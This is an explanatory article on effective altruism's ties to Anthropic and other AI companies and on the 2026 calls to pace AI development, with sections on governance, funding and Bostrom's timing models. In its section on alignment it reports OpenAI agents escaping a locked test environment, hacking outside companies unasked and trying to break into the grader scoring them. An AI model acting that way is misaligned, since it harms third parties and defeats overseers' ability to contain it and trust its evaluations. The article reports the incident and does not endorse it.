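# Effective altruism and the calls by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development

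## Effective altruism and the companies at the frontier of AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with the time and money available. It began in Oxford in 2009 with people who gave part of their income to charities they judged unusually effective. Some of its followers later believed that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity, and a number of them took jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has closer connections to the movement than most of these companies. In 2026 its leaders first asked for the option of a pause, a temporary halt to some part of AI development, and then for "pacing", a deliberate limit on how fast AI advances. Officials in the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism, which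 few people outside universities and the technology industry had known much about until then.

### From a giving pledge to AI

In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, decided to commit a large part of his income to effective charities, inspired by the ideas of ethicists such as Peter Singer. Many of his friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar, so he founded Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, and Bernadette Young, Ord's wife, who was then training as a physician. The organisation says it launched in November 2009, while the University of Oxford (2022) dates the launch to December. Early members included Singer and the development economists Rachel Glennerster and Michael Kremer.

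Members pledge at least 10% of their income. Within a year, 64 people had joined and pledged a total of $21 million. By March 2022, the university counted more than 7,000 members in 95 countries and pledges of more than $2.5 billion. Because the pledges cover lifetime earnings, members have donated much less than they have pledged. The charity later counted 9,602 members and about $378 million in donations.

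Giving away a tenth of one's income is an old religious custom. Effective altruism's method for choosing where the money goes is newer. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) compares it to a math problem: which causes save the most lives, or do the most good, per dollar? If, hypothetically, one charity prevented a death for every $5,000 and another for every $50,000, a $50,000 gift would prevent ten deaths through the first and one through the second. An effective altruist would say that the donor's personal attachment to the second charity does not justify the other nine deaths. In the 2010s, as the movement spread through universities, philanthropy and online communities, this reasoning led members to focus mainly on malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*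 (Scribner, 2026).

The same arithmetic can favor work to prevent human extinction. About eight billion people are alive today, so a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. The charity that saves a life for $5,000 would need $40 million to do the same. If the project costs less than that, it saves more lives per dollar, even without counting the people who would be born later if humanity survives. Many effective altruists also believe that AI has a good chance of destroying humanity unless researchers find ways to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. Someone who accepts both the arithmetic and that belief has a strong reason to move money and working hours from fighting malaria to making AI safe.

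The weak point is the one-in-a-million figure. Researchers can count deaths in villages with and without bed nets, but nobody can run the equivalent trial for human extinction. The figure therefore has to come from argument and judgment, and a small change in it reverses the ranking. When it turned to AI, a movement that prided itself on evidence had to accept a much less direct kind. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October, recalls in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that he found the new cause "a little bit off-putting" at first, though he now thinks he was totally wrong.

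Not all of the movement turned to AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement without directing it, told the same reporter that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for many years received much more money. He gave no figures, and he was speaking when the movement's link with AI had become a political liability, but his distinction between emphasis and money is still useful. A 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, which Forlini cites, found that the movement's followers were mostly male, highly educated and left-leaning, with an average age of 32. The movement lost much of its standing in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known effective altruist, and a court later convicted him of fraud. EA has no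 leader or spokesperson, so a claim that "EA" wants something from AI policy needs to identify a particular person, funder or organisation that wants it.

### The basic terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a leading moral priority. A longtermist might well choose to make a civilisation-ending pandemic slightly less likely over the next century rather than save a thousand people this year. People can support effective altruism, or worry about AI, without holding this view. If AI could cause a catastrophe within ten or twenty years, most of the people it would kill are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is reason enough to worry.

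An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A large enough asteroid is the standard example. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if everyone lived through it. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe because humanity could recover from it.

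Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a clear failure of alignment in July 2026. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, they also tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Amodei notes that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he worries about a group of agents that is just as misaligned and more capable. Capability, meaning what a system can do, is separate from alignment, so a badly aligned system may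 be harmless for as long as it is weak.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The word "lab" comes from research, though these are large commercial firms. There is no official list of them, but *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement by employees of "frontier AI companies", is a rough guide. Its signers include senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the smaller firm Thinking Machines.

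People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different things. In its broad sense, it means using AI models to build better AI models. A model writes much of the code for its successor, the successor is better at writing code, and the next round goes faster. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

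The company also gives each new model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own products, and it cautions against reading the speedup as a gain in real training. People also still chose which problems to pursue, which the models did badly.

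In its narrow sense, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic used the term that way in June and wrote, "We are not there yet." Scientific American loosened the definition slightly, to systems that build their successors "with little human input". By September Amodei was using the broad sense and wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. Readers who miss this change will think that Anthropic announced in September what it had denied in June. When Anthropic or Amodei writes "full" recursive self-improvement, they mean the narrow sense.

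### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*). They included Amodei and his sister Daniela, now the company's president. The company dates the start of its work to 2021. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the founding idea that the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, so a careful company at the front of the field could lower the risk from everyone's models as well as its own. Early staff and funders had strong ties to EA, though Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister has identified as an effective altruist.

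Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, gives that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

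A public benefit charter is meant to give directors room to refuse a high offer for their company if they think the sale would harm the public. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference this makes with the sale of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter does not require directors to refuse such an offer, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic keeps wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. OpenAI has the same legal form, so the form by itself does not set Anthropic apart.

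Anthropic's control structure is more unusual. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors, so investors who buy ordinary shares cannot outvote them. The founders and the directors elected by the trust would therefore decide whether Anthropic gives up a large amount of revenue for the sake of safety.

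Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure of a year earlier. On 19 November its shares began trading on the Nasdaq after an initial public offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering left the company worth $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Even before the sale, Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei's proposals, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic "is currently winning that AI race". Success has also lost the company allies, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes its acrimonious split with the safety movement that helped to create it.

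### The statements of 2026

Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on 4 June. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July with Amodei among its signers. It had more than 1,200 signers by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, a date inferred from *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Lotz (2026) reported on the second part in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

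A company with roots near effective altruism, and with a strong claim to be ahead of its rivals, is asking the whole field to slow down. This raises three questions. The first is what people, money and ideas effective altruism contributed, and whether it also organised the call, as some of its opponents allege. The second is whether the case for slowing down holds, which depends on what the extra time would achieve and on who else would have to slow down. The third is who would gain from a slowdown. The answer to the third won't settle the second, since people can profit from a sound argument or sincerely believe a bad one. But much of what the public knows about the most advanced models comes from the companies that build them, so what those companies stand to gain matters a good deal when judging that information.

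## How close effective altruism and the AI labs have been

Effective altruists have worked at the leading AI companies, invested in them, sat on their boards and supplied some of their arguments. These ties amount to influence only if a company made some decision differently because of them.

The evidence needed to show influence depends on the kind of tie. An engineer who once signed a giving pledge has a connection with the movement, but to show influence, a person would need to have real discretion and use it in a way that the job alone doesn't explain. Money matters if the company would have struggled to replace it, or if it came with conditions. Board members vote, so a record of their votes would settle most questions, but companies rarely publish one. Ideas are the hardest to trace. Even if an argument appears in the movement's writing before a company gives it as a reason, both may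 have taken it from another source, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which effective altruists and AI researchers both read.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He also wrote a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. His sister Daniela recalled on a podcast that he was a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, before effective altruism had a name.

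The best evidence of how close these people were is a disclosure from 2017, four years before Anthropic began work. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which was about to fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The couple have since married, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

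The ties went beyond the founding family. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early Anthropic employee, was the 67th person to sign the pledge and was once married to William MacAskill. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of the movement, has recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers. One Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote in 2025 that many colleagues did too, though this was an impression rather than a count. The employee also thought Anthropic was far closer to EA in spirit than almost any other large company, but far less close than an actual EA organisation.

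It is harder to say what these people did differently because of EA. One of Anthropic's stated values is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which sounds like longtermism, though many companies would endorse the same statement. EA ties did not slow anyone down either. While Amodei was close to Karnofsky, he was also helping to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should enlarge its model as fast as possible and hold back the release, so if EA shaped that advice, it sped up the technology. An Anthropic employee disputes Hao's reliability on the company.

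### The first investors

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested. The company did not publish how much either man contributed. A second round in 2022 raised $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. FTX thus supplied about 70% of the money raised in the first two rounds.

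FTX made by far the largest EA-linked investment in Anthropic, but its shares carried no votes, so they gave Bankman-Fried no formal say in the company. Tallinn has pointed out that FTX invested when Anthropic was already well under way.

Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have done without the earlier money. He has said that the founders could easily have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but chose investors like him because they did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part. Critics in the safety movement reply that Anthropic would have had a harder start if he and Moskovitz had refused and the wider community had opposed the company. Tallinn has an interest in his view, since it makes him less responsible for what Anthropic went on to build. Still, the founders had built some of the best-known models in the world, and someone else would very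 likely have paid for more.

Unlike a venture fund, the early investors could offer Anthropic their approval. Tallinn concedes that "aligned" investors may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. The computer scientist Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or bias his own judgment of them. Tallinn also worried about signalling approval, but he invested.

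### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors began as a committee written into the company's 2021 investment documents. Anthropic redesigned it before it had elected anyone and announced the new version in 2023. A special class of stock would let the five trustees elect a growing share of the board, rising to a majority within four years.

Anthropic reasoned that in an ordinary corporation, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Customers and suppliers can at least bargain over price, but a member of the public who might die in an AI catastrophe has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. The trustees were to give directors a reason to consider such people, for example by checking a new model for catastrophic risks when the company would rather be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to interfere in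 everyday business.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Zachary Robinson, now head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was then running Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several EA projects. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, had been a managing director at GiveWell and had spoken at several EA conferences. Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had funded for years, but she had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed. A defender of Anthropic has remarked that taking a Catholic donor's money doesn't make a charity Catholic. Jason Matheny was head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. By a cautious count, three of the five had worked for or advised EA organisations.

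Most of them have left. Matheny and Christiano went first, and Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Robinson and Bahl had finished their terms. When the company published *When AI builds itself* in June, the trustees were Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, an awkward move for someone whose job had been to be independent of management. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's arrival in October. One seat remained empty. Of the four current trustees, only Shah has a background in the movement.

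The trustees' choices of directors don't look much like EA either. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out who elected each of the seven board seats in early October. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the preferred investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The trust had the right to elect a fourth director, which would have given its choices a majority, but that seat had been empty since May. The vacancy mattered because a board of six can split three against three, and the chief executive breaks ties.

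From the start, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust and its powers without its consent. Fortune (2026) describes an academic paper that judges the arrangement better than OpenAI's, while noting that investors can terminate the trust. loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who worked on the design compare the trustees with a hospital's directors, who appoint their own successors. Those directors, however, have no stockholders who can vote to change the rules.

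The share sale of November 2026 gave the founders more control. They hold 50.1% of the general vote, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provides for a class of employee stock that votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

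Anthropic's defenders point to the information the trustees receive. One employee says the company consults them on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs, and sends them reports on capabilities and safeguards before it releases a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) adds that having a trustee as well known as Bernanke makes it more embarrassing to ignore the trust's advice. Neither account describes the trustees stopping or delaying a release.

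### The OpenAI grant of 2017

OpenAI's tie to the movement was simpler, because Open Philanthropy wrote down what it wanted from its funding. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI used the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

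Open Philanthropy's justification is a good example of EA reasoning, since it said it would invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that studied the risks without building anything. Open Philanthropy also admitted that it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI's founding idea that distributing AI broadly would make it safer. It thought broad distribution might make AI more dangerous.

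*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a blog post from that spring, said the $30 million grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Its author doubted that OpenAI needed the money and concluded that it was getting an endorsement. The figures support the doubt about need, since OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion and the grant was about 3% of what it could in theory call on. One defender of the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky afterwards, thought that without it OpenAI would just have looked for investors sooner. A sceptic answered that a company short of cash runs fewer experiments and may have to accept worse terms, either of which could have slowed OpenAI down.

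The right question about Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board is the one Open Philanthropy set itself in advance, whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Supporters say that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and pushed the other leaders to spend time on them, and that confidentiality prevents them from saying more. That may well be true, but although Karnofsky had a vote and a clear purpose, outsiders can't point to a decision he influenced.

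### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman had his job back. Many people in the technology industry came to believe that effective altruists had tried to take down the company.

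They had some grounds. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against Altman, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Another, Tasha McCauley, was on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. Emmett Shear, whom the board then chose as interim chief executive, had links to the rationalists, an online community that overlaps with EA and has worried about AI for longer.

But Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves. The board had six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, so a majority required all four of the others. The other two votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Neither was part of the effective altruism movement. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed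 the episode for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

People who still think EA influenced the dismissal answer that some of the alleged untruths were about safety procedures, so honesty and safety were never separate complaints. They add that Sutskever changed sides once everyone was treating the fight as a referendum on EA. Both points have some merit. A director who fears AI will probably look harder at what the chief executive says about safety, and mind more when it is false. That could explain why two directors were alert, but not why D'Angelo, whose vote was needed, supported the dismissal.

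### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has much weaker ties to effective altruism. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, which three researchers founded in London in 2010, but Google bought the company in 2014 and has controlled it since. In 2017 Open Philanthropy considered DeepMind and OpenAI the two organisations best suited to its purposes, and OpenAI gave it a board seat. Some of DeepMind's safety researchers take part in the movement's discussions, but safety staff do not always favour caution. According to Hao, Geoffrey Irving brought a memo on the benefits of building larger language models when he moved to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety group in 2019.

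### The dispute over candour

When *Wired* asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei also now keeps his distance from the movement, as eNCA reported in November 2026.

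A post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, soon called such answers misleading. Its author listed the pledges, the shared house, the marriage, the investors and the trustees at the time (Robinson, Shah and Bahl). The author would have been satisfied if Anthropic's leaders had said that many people there were motivated by EA principles, and didn't want the company to describe itself as an EA company. The author worried that a company that was evasive about facts anyone could look up might also be evasive about more important things. One commenter quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website, which said they were "both excited about effective altruism". Several others, including some who agreed with the post, thought that quoting a wedding website was unfair.

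Anthropic's defenders argued that the answers were true. Dario Amodei and Askell had signed their pledges more than ten years earlier, when effective altruism mostly meant giving to good charities, and at least one other early signer has since disowned the movement. The defenders also argued that a person can want to do good and use evidence to do it without belonging to a social scene. One commenter contrasted a firm that happens to employ many Mormons with one that calls itself Mormon. Another, who works at Anthropic, said they would not have given those answers but pointed out that journalists pick the most damaging lines from long interviews.

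Whether Daniela Amodei identifies with EA is for her to say. Her remark about expertise is harder to defend, given her husband's career and her own earlier enthusiasm, and a reader who knew only Askell's answer would have had the wrong picture of the company. The critics are right about that, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic's leaders take direction from the movement. Much of the fiercest criticism of Anthropic comes from effective altruists, which is evidence against it. People who play down an old association may be hiding a loyalty, or they may just be embarrassed by the association, as FTX gave people reason to be.

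### Which decisions would have been different?

The strongest evidence that effective altruism influenced Anthropic is the creation of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few founders would let people with no stake in the company choose most of its board, and fewer still would include a former GiveWell manager and the head of an EA charity among the first trustees. The plan was already in the documents from 2021, when the lead investor worried more about extinction than about returns. A venture fund might have agreed to it, but would probably have wanted more in exchange. But the founders came from OpenAI, where a nonprofit board already controlled a business, so they had a model to copy that owed little to EA. EA probably did influence Anthropic, but the evidence is more in the trust's existence and first members than in anything the trustees are known to have done.

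DeepMind has the weakest link to effective altruism. An early investor sold their stake long ago, and no board seat or known decision connects the movement to the company's work.

Neither effective altruism's money nor its role in governance explains much about Anthropic's 2026 calls for a slowdown. Bankman-Fried's shares never had votes, and by June only one trustee had a background in EA. If the movement contributed to those calls, it was most likely through beliefs about AI that the founders had formed years before, in the company of people like Karnofsky. Those beliefs would explain why the founders worried about AI but not why they called for a slowdown, because people who shared the worry have long disagreed about whether to build the technology faster or slower.

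## What effective altruist ideas imply about the speed of AI development

The best-known argument in effective altruism about the speed of technology is older than the movement. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated what humanity loses by being slow to settle the stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars and that each could support about ten billion people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

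Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers look like a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay technology only by years or decades. If the future will last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is also the average loss from raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

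The argument assumes that future lives will be worth living, that a life in a million years counts for as much as a life today, or nearly as much, and that adding more good lives makes the world better, even though people who never exist don't miss anything. Many people reject that last premise, and without it the enormous number of possible future lives no longer counts in the argument. Anyone who uses the argument to support slowing AI also has to show that a delay would make AI safer, which Bostrom did not claim in 2003.

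The ten-million-year figure also leaves out the other dangers of waiting. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end civilisation before safer AI arrives, and good AI might have helped to prevent it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. In this model, waiting is worthwhile only while the chance that AGI goes well grows by a larger proportion each year than the yearly risk from everything else. If the other dangers came to 0.1% a year, for example, a year's delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points, which is still small but a million times what Bostrom's exchange rate implies. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could become a rational gamble for humanity.

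### Counting only people alive today

A "person-affecting" moral view holds that an outcome can be bad only when it is bad for someone. On such a view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone now alive, and the loss of people who would have been born later doesn't make it worse. Bostrom considered this view in 2003 and concluded that if advanced technology might let people now alive live very much longer, delay matters a lot, because many of them will die of old age before it arrives.

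About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 60 million lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay would therefore save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that risk by about 0.75 percentage points.

The answer falls quickly under weaker assumptions about what AI would do.

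| Assumption about AI | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| It would prevent every death | 0.75 percentage points |
| It would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| It would prevent one death in ten | 0.08 |
| It would prevent every death, but give each person only ten more years | 0.19 |
| It would prevent every death, but has a 20% chance of killing everyone first | 0.60 |

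The ten-year case counts years of life instead of lives. A year's delay would take ten years from each of 60 million people, for a total of 600 million years. In an extinction, people would lose about 320 billion years, if the average person has 40 years left.

A year's delay would cause about as many people to miss out on the new cures in the end, even if hospitals adopted them slowly. If adoption took fifteen years, the delay would push every stage of it back by a year. The result depends more on the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent. The figure of 0.75 assumes that AI would prevent all of them, which is extreme, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess for someone who counts only deaths. Someone who also expected AI to end poverty and chronic pain would want a larger cut in risk to justify the wait.

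### Bostrom's later work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, written 23 years later, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, if it doesn't kill them, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives them about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

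That is a threshold for average life expectancy, and it doesn't follow that a 97% risk would be acceptable. Bostrom himself points out that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He also considers waiting for safer AI, which the simple model rules out. If p is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, the best time to wait is:

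t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the optimal choice in the model is to launch immediately. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the optimal wait is zero when today's risk is 5%, about eight months when it is 20%, and about nine years when it is 50%.

These short waits depend heavily on the yearly death rate in Bostrom's model. He sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so that people have 40 more years to live on average, but only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Using 0.75% instead lengthens the best wait at a 20% risk from eight months to more than eleven years. A constant rate of 0.75% is also unrealistic, because it would give people another 133 years on average. Most people have a low risk of dying now and a much higher one later. For a delay of a few years, the lower rate is more accurate,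 so the model overstates the harm of a short wait.

Bostrom's advice about when to wait depends less on that number. He expects safety researchers to learn most once they can test the dangerous system itself, with very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before releasing it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). In some of his scenarios, the best course is to speed up beforehand to leave time for the pause.

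The best date also depends on a person's age and health. A healthy 20-year-old can wait a decade for safer AI, while an 85-year-old with heart disease probably can't. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, strengthens the case for speed.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He put a recent paper by Amodei in the same category. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and he told readers on the forum LessWrong that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He sees it as one possible member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each get some of the votes. One reader still expected people to quote the surgery comparison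 in favour of speed and forget the qualifications.

### Why effective altruists disagree about slowing down

A year's delay is worth more to someone who thinks AI is very dangerous. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers a 25% risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is more than any figure in the table. It lowers a 5% risk by only 0.5 points, which is less than 0.75.

Both estimates have supporters. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The median estimate was 25%, and the range was 5% to 95%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half the respondents in an earlier survey of AI researchers in general put the chance of AI causing such an outcome at 5% or more, but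 it criticises how the survey framed the question. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that estimates of this kind alarmed a much wider public in September, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post spread online.

Neither survey asked about extinction alone. People could survive but permanently lose control of their future, and one summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely. Using 25% as the chance that everybody dies in the break-even calculation will therefore overstate the case for delay.

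People who agree about the risk may still disagree about whether researchers could use the extra time well. If the models that matter don't exist yet, safety researchers have to practise on weaker ones. Meanwhile chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work into secret military programmes. But one summit attendee wanted much more effort to go into a slowdown because the full-speed alternatives looked so fragile. The dispute is partly about how close the dangerous systems are. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to pause late could reasonably think it is already time to pause.

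Effective altruists also disagree about who would lead if a careful company slowed down. The delay could raise the risk if it let a careless rival get ahead. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, thinks that if progress suddenly speeds up, the first lab to reach recursive self-improvement could gain the equivalent of many years on the others, which gives them all more reason to race. But according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he also thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as systems get closer to it. Someone who shares both beliefs could support a joint slowdown but oppose a single company slowing down alone.

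### Would a utilitarian let AI replace humanity?

An AI that killed or displaced humanity might then build its own civilisation, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would probably leave nobody to build another. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk was about the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AIs. If those AIs were conscious and happy, a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, might not see humanity's replacement as a loss.

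Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, thinks this makes utilitarians at AI companies a danger to everyone else. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) appeared three days before Amodei's call to pace the frontier. Hendrycks starts from the utilitarian principle that wellbeing matters equally whoever has it. On that principle, if AIs could get more pleasure than people from the same electricity, and could be far more numerous, giving them the resources would do more good. Critics of utilitarianism have long used such an imaginary creature, the "utility monster", to argue that the theory must be wrong, and Hendrycks thinks AI could make it real.

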